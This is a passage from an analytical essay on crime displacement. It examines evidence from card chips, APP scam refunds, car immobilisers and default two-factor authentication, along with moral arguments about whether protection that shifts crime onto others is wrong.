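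This fraud moved to new places, but its victims did not necessarily change. A criminal who copied a card in Leeds and used it in Florida was still taking money from a British account. The shop or cash machine without a chip reader was outside the protection, but whether its owner lost anything depended on the card companies' rules.

Australia had a similar gap within one country. Shops without chip readers became liable for counterfeit fraud in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to convert. King found that counterfeiting increased after the shops' deadlines because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines. In 2017, counterfeiting dropped to its lowest level since the switch to chips began. The Netherlands kept stripes longer than most of its neighbours, and its losses from copied cards rose from €2.5 million in 2005 to more than €35 million in 2009.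 This is consistent with criminals moving there from countries with chips, but Sullivan doesn't trace where they had worked before.

### How much card fraud moved

Between 2005 and 2010, counterfeit losses on British cards fell by £49 million and losses on remote purchases rose by £43 million. Dividing the rise by the fall suggests a displacement rate of 88%, but online shopping was growing quickly and would have brought more fraud anyway. The calculation also ignores lost and stolen cards, on which losses fell every year. The result depends heavily on the end date, since both types of loss in the table were higher in 2008 than in 2005.

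Total card fraud in Britain fell from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011. Sullivan credits the decline in counterfeit and remote fraud after 2008 to the spread of chip readers in foreign shops and of 3-D Secure, a system that asks online buyers for an extra PIN or password. Chips alone had moved a lot of fraud elsewhere, and much of the overall reduction came only after more foreign and online shops added these protections.

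American data can be adjusted for the growth of online spending. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, as chip cards spread, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. If fraud per dollar spent had stayed at its 2015 level, each kind would have totaled about $3.79 billion in 2016. In-person fraud was about $0.88 billion below that figure and remote fraud about $0.78 billion above it, which gives a displacement rate of 89%.

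That still assumes the remote fraud rate would have stayed the same without chips. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, found that the rate on the big debit card networks was already rising before the switch, from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015. If the rate for all cards would have kept rising at that pace without chips, the unexplained increase in remote fraud falls to about $0.47 billion and the displacement rate to 53%. Her debit figures suggest even less displacement, because the remote fraud rate rose more slowly in the two years after the switch began than in the two years before.

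There may have been less displacement in the United States because criminals had less reason to give up counterfeiting cards. In another Kansas City Fed briefing, Hayashi found that the counterfeit fraud rate on the big debit networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back at 9.1 cents by 2021. Criminals could put stolen data on a card and deliberately damage its chip so that the terminal would read the stripe instead. In France and Australia, the counterfeit rate was around 0.1 cents. A weak protection can have a low displacement rate because it prevents few attacks.

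I would not put a single number on how much fraud chip cards displaced. The evidence is strong that criminals moved to terminals that still read magnetic stripes. The evidence that they moved to online purchases is weaker, because the American figures for the first year are compatible with anything from almost no displacement to almost complete displacement.

Who paid for the fraud also changed. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) found that victims' average out-of-pocket losses fell between 2014 and 2016, and attributes much of the drop to chips. Online fraud is often easier to dispute than fraud with a copied card, because the victim still has the card and the bank can check where the order came from. But American shops are generally liable for remote fraud unless they use 3-D Secure. According to Hayashi, shops' losses from remote fraud on the big debit networks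 rose from 10 cents per $100 in 2011 to 15 cents in 2019, while banks' losses stayed at about 4 cents.

Europe now requires a second proof of identity for many electronic payments. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require this check. This large difference isn't evidence that the rule shifted fraud to payments leaving the area, because these payments could have been riskier before the rule too.

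### Cloned voices and copied faces

Card chips and passwords do little against a criminal who persuades the victim to send the money. AI can now imitate a voice from a short recording or put someone's face on a video call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting with what appeared to be senior colleagues.

Companies such as Pindrop sell call centres software that checks calls for signs of a synthetic voice. A bank that buys it can catch a criminal who phones the bank posing as a customer, but the software can't help when the criminal phones the customer posing as a grandchild. The customer then has to rely on their own suspicion, or on the bank noticing an unusual payment afterwards.

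Diversion between banks is plausible here, because a criminal with stolen details for customers of several banks can easily call a different bank. To detect it, researchers would need the banks' own counts of suspicious calls before and after one of them installed the software.

Organisations can also buy protections that individuals can't. Microsoft, for example, sells businesses an email setting that flags messages imitating people on a list, such as the finance director, and personal accounts have no equivalent. But a criminal who wants a company to pay a false invoice can't get the same payment from a family, so diverted attacks are most likely to reach other unprotected companies, especially those on cheaper plans.

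Famous people have had some protections first. When YouTube launched likeness detection in October 2025, it offered the tool to creators in its revenue-sharing programme. Once creators provided an identity document and a video of their face, YouTube looked for videos that seemed to show an AI-made copy of that face, and the creators could ask for their removal. Starting with creators made some sense, because their faces are easy to copy from their videos and fraudsters have reason to target their audiences. A teacher imitated by a pupil could also complain to YouTube, but had to find the video first.

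Rules that shield public figures don't always leave private people worse off. At its launch in September 2025, OpenAI's video generator Sora blocked videos of public figures who had not agreed to appear. Private people were protected because the model had no information about their appearance and OpenAI restricted uploads of photos showing real people. The risk was larger on services that accepted any photo, where a rule covering only celebrities would leave everyone else exposed.

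Coverage can vary by language too. Developers need recordings to train cloned-voice detectors, and far more are available in English than in most other languages, so I expect the detectors to make more mistakes in those languages. AI translation also makes it easier for criminals to work in languages they don't speak.

For all these protections, the evidence shows that coverage is unequal, but not that protecting some people shifts crime onto others. A detector that works badly in Somali leaves Somali speakers less safe, but that doesn't mean criminals target them because English speakers have a better one.

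### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Only some banks had joined a voluntary code on refunds, so a victim's chance of getting the money back depended heavily on which bank they used. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that in the first half of 2024, the fraud rate on incoming payments was 41 times higher at firms outside the 14 largest banking groups than at those groups.

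In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for most domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. If a scammer persuades someone to send £10,000 from a large bank to an account at a small one, the small bank now owes £5,000, when previously it might have lost nothing. This gives it a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money.

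Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, found that the value of these scams was £73 million (21%) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention and administration, which was less than the fall in the value of scams.

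The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. However, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming scams reduced them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve by chance, but many told the evaluators that the rule had led them to tighten their checks.

At one of the five firms with the lowest rates of outgoing scams, the rate rose by 64%. Scammers might have moved to its customers, but the amounts would be small. The worst firms started at 12 to 14 times the rate of the best. If the best firms' starting rate is set at 1, a 64% rise at one of them would take it to 1.64, while a 43% fall at one of the worst would take it from 13 to about 7.4.

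More likely, scams moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they had been growing since before the PSR finalised the rule. Frontier Economics concluded that the rule probably caused some of the increase but could not say how much.

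A rough calculation gives a wide range for the displacement rate. Many of the crypto payments are already in the domestic total that fell by £73 million. If all of them are, losses to other domestic scams fell by £167 million, while losses to crypto and foreign scams together rose by £133 million. The displacement rate would be 80% if that entire rise had moved from other domestic scams, and 23% if only the foreign part had. These figures come from different datasets, which count scams at different dates, so neither percentage is a firm limit. Even at 80%, total losses would have fallen by £34 million.

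Victims can still lose more when a scam moves to a payment that the refund rule doesn't cover. According to PSR (2026), banks refunded 88% of the losses covered by the rule between October 2024 and March 2026. If a scammer steers someone to a crypto exchange instead, the victim has no right to a refund under the rule. Most people probably don't know in advance which payments are covered, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed.

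Compulsory refunds have not made coverage equal between banks either. Firms that had joined the old voluntary code refunded between 48% and 94% of scam losses, while the others refunded between 21% and 45%. Part of this gap comes from differences in how firms record scams and in how many of their customers' payments fall outside the rule. But firms also judge customers differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that exception.

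I think the rule is still a good example of how to reduce diversion. A refund doesn't send a scammer to somebody else, because the scammer keeps the money either way. Stronger checks can divert scammers, but the rule gave the strongest reason to improve to the firms where scammers collected the most money. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation on the policy for December 2026, and extending it to more kinds of payment would address the most visible diversion.

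### A right to have intimate images removed

"Nudify" tools turn an ordinary photo of a person into a sexual image. The US Take It Down Act requires websites and apps where users post content to remove an intimate image shared without the subject's consent, including an AI-made one, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also remove identical copies they know about. The duty took effect on 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation.

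Unlike YouTube's tool, this right doesn't depend on having an audience. Because everyone has it, it gives the person who made the image no reason to pick a different victim. They might instead post the image on a site that ignores American law, but the victim would be the same.

But under the Act, victims have to find the image themselves before they can ask for its removal, whereas YouTube's tool searches on the creator's behalf. Victims may have to file a new request for a slightly altered copy, and thousands of people may have seen the original by the time the platform responds. The right is therefore more useful to someone who can pay a company to watch for new copies.

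The results so far are mostly about enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set up a website for complaints, and JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency told 12 nudify sites to comply. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises people whose requests have gone unanswered. To judge whether the Act works, I would want to know how many requests platforms received, how many they met within 48 hours, and how often the same images reappeared elsewhere.

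Minnesota has tried to stop the images at an earlier stage, with a law against the nudification technology itself. The AI company xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but argues that the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad.

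## Who bears the loss, and whether shifting it is wrong

"Bearing the risk" can mean several things, including being more likely to meet a scammer and losing more when it happens, and a group may do badly on one measure and well on another. For example, a British bank customer may be no more likely than her neighbour to meet a scammer, but if the scammer steers her towards a crypto exchange, she stands to lose more because the refund rule doesn't cover the payment.

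It can refer to the chance of an attack, the money lost, the loss compared with what the victim can absorb, or the cost of avoiding attacks. Suppose a town has a large hospital and a small clinic:

| | Hospital | Clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an attack each year | 10% | 4% |
| Money lost per attack | $2 million | $150,000 |
| Savings to cover a loss | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Yearly spending on security | $400,000 | $3,000 |

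Attackers are more likely to choose the hospital, and an attack would cost it more. But the hospital could pay for ten attacks out of its savings, while one could close the clinic. Suppose the clinic's owner stops taking online bookings to reduce the risk. The chance of an attack drops to 1%, which saves $4,500 a year in expected losses, but the clinic loses $12,000 a year in business, which a count of attacks would leave out.

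Real ransoms differ in a similar way. Going by the medians in the Sophos survey, a firm with revenue of $10 billion would pay $5.7 million, or about 0.06% of a year's revenue. A firm with revenue of $10 million would pay only $50,000, but that is 0.5% of its revenue.

The burden of avoiding crime is easy to miss because much of it isn't a monetary expense. Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, cites an estimate that Americans spend almost $90 billion worth of time a year locking doors and looking for keys. Mikos also cites a survey of Washington, D.C., in which wealthier households were more likely to add locks because of crime, and poorer ones were more likely to stay at home at night.

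Who bears the loss depends on which people one compares, even for a single measure. Decreuse, Mongrain and van Ypersele's *Crime, wealth, and protection* reports that rich neighbourhoods in Canada suffer less crime than poor ones and invest more in protection, but that within a neighbourhood, richer people are more likely to be victims.

### Is shifting crime pure waste?

Suppose a driver buys a visible steering-wheel lock for $20, and a thief takes the next car instead. If each car is worth $10,000, the lock shifts a $10,000 loss from one driver to another. Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, calls crime prevention a zero-sum game for society if crime merely moves. Counting the price of the lock, the two drivers together are $20 worse off. According to Mikos, some American local governments have refused to let developers restrict access to housing communities because they feared that crime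 would move elsewhere.

This argument assumes that both victims lose the same amount. Mikos replies that some people suffer far more than others from the same crime, and calls these people "eggshell" victims, after the legal example of someone with an unusually thin skull. A burglar may take a ring that is irreplaceable to its owner but worth $200 to anyone else. The owner's attachment is an extra reason to protect the ring but doesn't make it more attractive to the burglar. If the people who would suffer most buy the most protection, the crimes they avoid will tend to fall on people who suffer less.

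In Mikos's main example, burglars rob ten of 100 households each year. Ten vulnerable households would each lose $30,000 if robbed, and the other 90 would each lose $10,000. An alarm costs $1,500 a year, always works, and sends the burglar to another house. Only the vulnerable households buy it, since it saves each of them an expected $3,000 a year.

Total burglary losses fall from $120,000 to $100,000, so society gains $5,000 after paying for the alarms. But the other 90 households now suffer all ten burglaries instead of nine. Each loses an extra $111 a year on average, and nobody compensates them.

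The gain also depends on the price. At $2,500, each of the ten households would still buy the alarm, because it would save them $3,000. But together they would spend $25,000 to reduce total losses by $20,000, leaving society worse off. Mikos acknowledges that people may buy too much protection of this kind and argues only that it is less wasteful than most economists had assumed.

### When money decides who gets protection

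The argument weakens if the people who would suffer most can't afford protection. Suppose the ten vulnerable households in Mikos's example can't raise $1,500, while ten wealthier households, which would lose only $10,000 each, buy alarms for peace of mind.

| Who buys alarms | Burglary losses | Cost of alarms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| The ten most vulnerable | $100,000 | $15,000 | $115,000 |
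| Ten wealthier households | $122,222 | $15,000 | $137,222 |

Every row has the same number of burglaries. But when the wealthier households buy the alarms, burglaries shift towards a group that includes all the vulnerable households, so losses rise even without counting the cost of the alarms.

Mikos expects this problem to be small. Poor households have less to steal, so a burglar who avoids one rich house will probably try another rich one. Some of the poor households that burglars do target will not be especially vulnerable. Many protections are also cheap, and neighbourhood watches take time rather than money. The evidence from Buenos Aires weakens the first reason, because burglary there shifted towards poorer homes, though diversion may not have been the cause. Online, a small firm's customer records may be worth as much per person as a bank's, so a firm with little money can still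 be an attractive target.

Cheap protection is a better answer. Most small firms can afford software updates and two-factor authentication, even if many don't use them. But no cheap tool can replace a restricted flaw-finding model or a team of analysts.

Ransomware is also an exception to the assumption that criminals gain nothing from a victim's extra suffering. A hospital that can't treat patients without its records may pay more to get them back, so gangs have a reason to seek out victims who would suffer badly. Protecting those victims can then prevent some attacks as well as shift others. In another of Mikos's examples, 20 houses each contain $10,000 and 80 contain $5,000. One burglar won't work for less than $6,000 a house, and another will work for anything above $3,000. Each robs ten houses a year. If the 20 richer houses get protection, the first burglar stops and the second moves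 to poorer houses. Burglaries fall by half, and total losses fall from $200,000 to $50,000.

Mikos thinks individuals know better than governments how much a crime would hurt them. He therefore worries that subsidies could lead some people to take protection just because it is cheap, shifting crime to others who would lose more. His reasoning is plausible for family heirlooms but less so for a hospital, where much of the harm from an attack falls on patients, who don't set the security budget. The hospital may therefore be willing to pay far less for protection than the total harm would justify.

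For such targets, an outside body could allocate protection better than a market does. Anthropic tried to put protection where the total harm would be greatest by choosing organisations where an attack might affect more than 100 million people. But counting the people affected can miss a small clinic that one attack would close. Counting only dollars can miss it too, because replacing a $30,000 loss at a wealthy firm with a $10,000 loss at a firm with no savings lowers total losses but may bankrupt the second firm.

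### Stepping aside and pushing someone into the way

Suppose a truck with failed brakes is heading towards someone on a narrow road. Most people think that person may jump aside, even if the truck then hits somebody standing behind. But few think the person may drag somebody in front as a shield. The philosophers Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen discussed this contrast in their 1988 paper "Ducking Harm". The contrast is puzzling because in both cases one person escapes and another gets hurt.

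*Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (McMahan 1994) applies the distinction between doing harm and allowing it to a person who jumps out of a truck's path when someone else is behind them. Staying put would shield the other person, and McMahan regards withdrawing that shield as refusing to save someone rather than as harming them. He makes exceptions for people who are to blame for the threat and for those who jump because they want the truck to hit the other person.

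Buying visible protection is much more like jumping out of a truck's path than like dragging someone else into it. A firm that repairs its software does nothing to its neighbour's computers, and the attacker still decides whether to attack anyone. Staying vulnerable might spare the neighbour an attack, but that hardly seems to give the firm a duty to remain an easy target. In one respect, buying protection is even easier to defend than jumping aside, because the truck is already heading for somebody, while a firm usually buys protection before any attacker has chosen a target.

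The buyer's intention could still matter. Mikos quotes an advertisement for a steering-wheel lock that says there are "so many others in the parking lot that don't have anything". A driver who buys the lock after reading this may foresee that a thief will take another car, but the lock would work just as well if the thief stole nothing. By contrast, a company that gives a gang a competitor's password in exchange for being left alone needs the gang to attack the competitor, which is much closer to using the competitor as a shield.

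McMahan distinguishes redirecting an existing threat from creating a new one, and thinks the case against redirecting is generally weaker. Redirecting a threat may be permissible if it reduces the total harm, or perhaps if it spreads the same harm among more people. A firm that diverted a flood of malicious traffic from its own servers to another firm's would be redirecting a threat, and would need a much better justification than a firm that had only installed a filter.

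Haslett (2011), in *Boulders and Trolleys*, instead proposes that the duty not to harm others has an exception for fair competition. A shop that wins customers from a rival harms the rival without wronging it, and the same might be true of firms that compete to be hard targets. But the competition may not be fair if one firm can buy a protection that its neighbour can't get at any price. Haslett's exception might then not cover the purchase, although the provider that set the entry rules would seem more to blame than the buyer.

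Protection bought in advance would rarely fall under the stricter principle that the first victim of a wrong must bear the loss rather than pass it to another innocent person, because there is no first victim yet. *On the Morality of Killing Human Shields* (2026) also rejects an argument of this kind as a reason for armies to give less weight to the lives of human shields.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, would reject the distinction because they think doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). They would ask only whether the purchase lowers total harm.

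### Acting as a group, and knowing who will be hit

One firm's purchase makes hardly any difference to any particular outsider, but thousands of purchases could make a large one. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) studies situations in which enough acts of a certain kind make things worse, although no single act seems to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit once argued that in some such cases we should consider what people do together. He withdrew that claim in a draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), and concluded that we never need to appeal to the effects of the group.

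Diversion seems to fit his later view, because each purchase has an effect of its own. In the earlier example, 100 firms each face a 20% risk of attack, and the displacement rate is 0.18. The first firm to buy protection diverts an average of 0.036 attacks a year to the others. If an attack costs $100,000, that is $3,600 of expected harm, or about $36 for each of the other 99 firms. The harm to each firm is small, but the total is 18% of the buyer's $20,000 benefit.

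Acting as a group makes a practical difference, however. If 30 firms join, they avoid $600,000 of expected losses a year and shift $108,000 onto the 70 outsiders, or about $1,500 each. A single firm would struggle to compensate 99 others at $36 apiece, but a club of 30 could use part of its fees to send outsiders warnings or pay for shared repairs. Because the club can reduce the harm much more easily, it has a stronger duty to do so.

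Public authorities have a further obligation. Britain's government faced it in June 1944, when Germany began attacking London with flying bombs. *London under attack* (Burri, 2016) describes how the Germans asked their spies where the bombs were landing, unaware that many of these spies worked for the British. The Germans were probably aiming at Charing Cross in central London, but the bombs fell on average about four miles to the south-east, in Dulwich. If the double agents made the bombs seem to be overshooting, the Germans would shorten the range and the bombs would fall about six miles further out.

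Officials estimated that this would save 2,200 lives a month compared with giving accurate reports, and 1,600 compared with telling the Germans they were on target. The military chiefs supported the plan. The ministers refused because they did not think the government should authorise heavier casualties in parts of South London. They asked instead for reports that would only confuse the enemy.

Burri thinks the ministers had a real moral reason for this, since a government owes all its civilians equal protection. But she argues that they gave it too much weight, because redirection would have saved many more lives, and confusing the enemy only made it harder to predict who would die, without protecting everyone equally. In *Why moral theorizing needs real cases* (2019), Burri also suggests that redirection could have been part of the best response overall.

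A government that helps choose the members of a restricted programme owes protection to the organisations it leaves out, whereas a private firm has no comparable duty to its competitors. The US government now has that role in the highest tier of Anthropic's programme. If protecting a power grid prevents enormous harm, the government may be right to protect it first, even if some attacks move to small water companies. Knowing where those attacks will go gives it a reason to help the water companies next. It still has that obligation if it chooses not to find out, because the companies would face the same attacks either way.

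### When buyers stop supporting public protection

Private protection could also harm outsiders even if it diverts no attacks to them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a service gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and push for improvements, which he called voice. If the people who care most about quality leave first, the service loses those most likely to push for improvements. Households that hire guards might likewise stop pressing for better policing, leaving everyone else with a worse police force.

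Suppose 100 households vote on a public patrol that would cost each of them $150 a year. The patrol is worth $300 to a household without private guards, but only $100 to one that already has them. If 40 households have guards, the proposal passes by 60 votes to 40. If 55 have them, it fails by 55 to 45, even though the patrol would provide $19,000 of benefits for $15,000. The 45 unguarded households each lose a net benefit of $150, whether or not the guards divert any burglars to them.

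In their 1998 paper "Private Government", Robert Helsley and William Strange modelled private organisations that add to the services a city provides, and found that the city may respond by providing less. Members then pay for some of what they used to get from the city, and people outside the organisation are left with the reduced public service.

The theory is stronger than the evidence for it. Mikos cites estimates that Americans spend between $160 billion and $300 billion a year on private precautions, more than the public budget for law enforcement. Spending on that scale shows that many people have some protection besides the police, but not that they vote against police funding. Leaving an area does more visible damage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Benefits and costs* (2009), a post on a legal blog, argues that residents and businesses that flee crime leave behind empty houses and fewer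 jobs, which makes things worse for those who stay. This cost of exit doesn't depend on anyone withdrawing political support.

People with private protection also have reasons to keep supporting public protection. A guard at the door doesn't help on the way to work, and in Buenos Aires better-off households reported more street robbery than poorer ones, so they still needed the police. Some private protections work only with public help. A Lojack is of little use unless the police follow its signal, so its owners benefit from a police force that responds quickly.

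The members of restricted AI programmes are in a similar position. Microsoft and JPMorganChase can use the best models on their own code, but they also run open-source software that volunteers maintain, so they benefit when those volunteers have enough time and money. They have less reason to care whether a rural clinic can get help after an attack. If support for public protection weakens, it will probably weaken first for services like these clinics, which large companies don't use.

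## Public and default-on protection

If every car on a street has the same lock, a thief gains nothing by trying the next one. Governments and companies have sometimes built a protection into every product of one kind, but they have usually started with new products, so owners of older ones have gone without it for years. Cars provide the longest record of what happens to owners of both new and older products.

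### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

A steering lock stops the wheel from turning once the driver has removed the key. West Germany required an anti-theft device in new cars from July 1961, and carmakers chose the steering lock. By the end of June 1962, every car on the road had to have one. In Britain, carmakers agreed with the government to fit steering locks only to new cars, starting in 1970 and 1971. Webb compared the results in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*.

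In West Germany, thieves took 20% fewer motor vehicles in 1963 than in 1960, and the risk per vehicle fell for several more years. The often-quoted 63% fall in car theft is wrong because the 1960 figure included motorcycles and the 1963 figure did not. Police did not count cars separately before 1963, so the immediate effect on car theft is unknown.

The German rule also covered motorcycles, except for the slowest mopeds, but it protected them poorly. A thief could break the lock by forcing the handlebars, or lift the front wheel and push the machine away. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of stolen vehicles. These thefts fell sharply after the country introduced a helmet law, and there was no sign that thieves went back to cars. Webb thinks protecting all cars at once may have ended young people's habit of stealing them.

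In Britain, vehicle theft was 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. New cars' share of stolen vehicles fell from 20.9% to 5.1%, while the risk to older cars nearly doubled. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, a summary of the original British study, concludes that owners will not get the full benefit unless all cars have locks at the same time.

But diversion probably explains only a small part of that near-doubling. Suppose thieves would have taken 1,000 vehicles without the locks, 209 new and 791 older. If locks cut thefts of new vehicles to 51 and all 158 averted thefts moved to older vehicles, thefts of older vehicles would rise by 20%, to 949. The rest of the rise must have come from the general growth in vehicle theft.

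### Engine immobilisers

An engine immobiliser keeps a car from starting without the right key, so thieves can't hot-wire it. In 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring one in every new car from October 1998. Carmakers began fitting them before the deadline, and the share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

To measure the effect, van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used records of car thefts in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. They followed 24 models, which had received the device in different years. This let them separate its effect from those of a car's age, its model, its year of manufacture and the year of the theft. Their estimates are differences in the logarithm of the theft rate, and a difference of *x* multiplies the rate by *e*ˣ:

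| Comparison | Estimate | Difference in theft risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars with the device, against cars without it | −0.72 | 51% lower |
| Cars with the device, against cars before the model had it | −0.46 | 37% lower |
| Cars without the device, after newer ones had it, against before | +0.26 | 30% higher |

The 2013 paper's figures of 72%, 46% and 26% come from treating the logarithms as percentages. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), reports a 40% overall reduction in theft.

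The first row overstates the benefit, just as the simple comparison between Mexican states overstated Lojack's benefit because diverted thefts raised the risk to cars without the device. The third row shows the harm to people left waiting. That estimate is only weakly significant, and the true increase could be anywhere from nothing to about 70%.

These estimates also suggest that total theft fell much less in the early years than the 40% implies. On average over the sample, 43% of cars had an immobiliser. If theft risk was 0.63 times its old level for those cars and 1.30 times for the other 57%, total theft was 0.43 × 0.63 + 0.57 × 1.30 = 1.01 times what it would have been without immobilisers, so the increase for older cars cancelled the gain for newer ones. The margin of error includes a fall of about a fifth, but the 40% is best read as the benefit once nearly every car has the device.

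Thieves couldn't see from the street whether a car had an immobiliser, but they could guess from its age, which Dutch number plates help to reveal. The last cars built without immobilisers had a lower theft rate than slightly older cars, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected ones.

The rule was cheap compared with the thefts it prevented. By the 2016 estimate, carmakers had to fit 34 cars at €50 each to avert one theft, a cost of €1,700. The 2013 paper cites estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the average cost of a vehicle theft to society. It also reports that about twenty years after the device came on the market, almost 90% of cars in the Netherlands had one, compared with about a third in the United States, which had no such rule.

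A government can shorten the wait by extending protection to cars already on the road, as parts of Australia and Canada did with immobilisers. CrimeSolutions' *Engine Immobilizers*, part of a US government collection of evidence on crime prevention, rates the device as effective based on Australian data.

### Stronger windows in new Dutch homes

Since 1999, builders in the Netherlands have had to fit new homes with burglary-resistant locks, windows and doors. In *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, Vollaard and van Ours (2011) used a national crime survey to compare homes finished shortly before and after the rule took effect. The yearly burglary risk was 1.1% in the older group and 0.8% in the newer one. After adjusting for differences between residents and neighbourhoods, the reduction was 26%. Vandalism, which the locks shouldn't affect, did not change.

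Burglars often tried the new homes anyway. The share of households reporting a failed attempt but no completed burglary rose from about 2.2% to 2.5% over two years. Burglars apparently couldn't tell from outside how strong the windows were, which would also have limited diversion to older homes.

Vollaard and van Ours looked for displacement by checking whether older homes had more burglaries in places with many new homes. They found no clear sign of it, but their test was much better at detecting displacement over short distances than over long ones. If every averted burglary had moved to an older home in the same area, the estimate should have been about +0.6. Within neighbourhoods it was −1.16, with a standard error of 0.88, so complete displacement to neighbours is unlikely. Across whole municipalities it was +0.85, with a standard error of 1.62, which is compatible with either no displacement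 or complete displacement.

The stronger windows and doors added about €430 to the cost of a home. Vollaard and van Ours value an averted burglary at €4,700, so a 0.28-percentage-point reduction in yearly burglary risk is worth about €13 a year, and the investment takes 33 years to pay for itself. They conclude that the benefits probably exceed the costs, which is plausible for a house that stands for a century. The margin is much narrower than for immobilisers, however.

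### Kias and Hyundais without immobilisers

Used Car News' *AG Coalition Settles with Kia, Hyundai* reports that Kia and Hyundai sold cars in the United States without anti-theft immobilisers from 2011 to 2022, although the same models had them in Canada and Europe. In 2015, immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' American models and 96% of other makers'.

Thieves worked out how to start the cars, and videos showing the method spread on social media. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026) found that 94% of the Kias and Hyundais stolen in Los Angeles in 2021 and 2022 were from model years 2011 to 2021. The wave of thefts there began before the videos became widely known, so the missing device had already given thieves an opportunity.

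In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update that blocks the theft method, along with a window sticker to warn thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) used American insurance claims to compare cars with and without the update. Theft claims were 46% lower for updated cars, but vandalism claims were 50% higher, possibly because thieves damaged the cars before discovering that they wouldn't start.

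Thefts also fell among cars without the update. Theft claims for all eligible cars, updated or not, fell by about 70% between the peak in mid-2023 and December 2024. The institute suggests that the update and the publicity around it discouraged thieves from trying these models at all. If so, they deterred more thefts than they diverted to cars without the sticker, although crime trends also fade for other reasons.

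National figures show no sign of a large shift in thefts to other makes. Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) reports that total vehicle thefts fell by 16.6% in 2024, to 850,708. According to Automotive Addicts, Hyundai and Kia's share of thefts dropped from 21% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. Thefts of all other makes therefore fell by about 11% in 2024 and by another 21% or so in 2025, when the national total dropped by 23%.

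Owners had to arrange the update themselves, which left many cars unprotected. By December 2024, nearly two years after the launch, the institute found that only 41% of eligible Hyundais had it. Hyundai's figure, reported a few months later, was 68%. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable models in Los Angeles will stay above normal until at least 2042. Theft claims for the two brands were close to the national average until 2020. Leaving out a cheap part for about a decade may therefore cause roughly two decades of extra thefts, increasingly from people who bought the cars second-hand.

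### Accounts that start out protected

Online companies can protect existing customers as well as new ones. In 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than one in ten active Google accounts used two-factor authentication, which the company had offered free for seven years. In late 2021 Google switched it on for more than 150 million people who had not asked for it, and later reported that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half.

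Microsoft did something similar for organisations. Since 2019 it has given new business customers "security defaults", which include two-factor authentication, and in 2022 it began extending them to existing customers. It reported that organisations using the defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers as a whole.

Neither figure comes from an experiment. Google began with accounts that already had a phone number or other backup on file, and their owners may have been more careful than average. Organisations that keep Microsoft's defaults also differ from those that switch them off. But coverage clearly increased, and the increase came from changing a setting rather than persuading 150 million people.

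Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these changes diverted attacks to other services. Many people reuse passwords, so a criminal who can no longer open a Google account with a stolen password might try it at a small shop or a local mail provider. Researchers could check whether such attempts rose soon after Google enrolled each group of users.

Microsoft has also moved a protection from its premium plans to its standard ones. In 2023, Chinese hackers read email at about 25 organisations that used Microsoft's service. The US State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for more detailed activity logs, which customers on cheaper plans didn't have. After criticism from the US government and others, Microsoft agreed to include those logs in its standard plans. The company had already built the logging system, so excluding customers on cheaper plans had protected revenue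 rather than prevented crowding.

### Who provides the protection, and who pays

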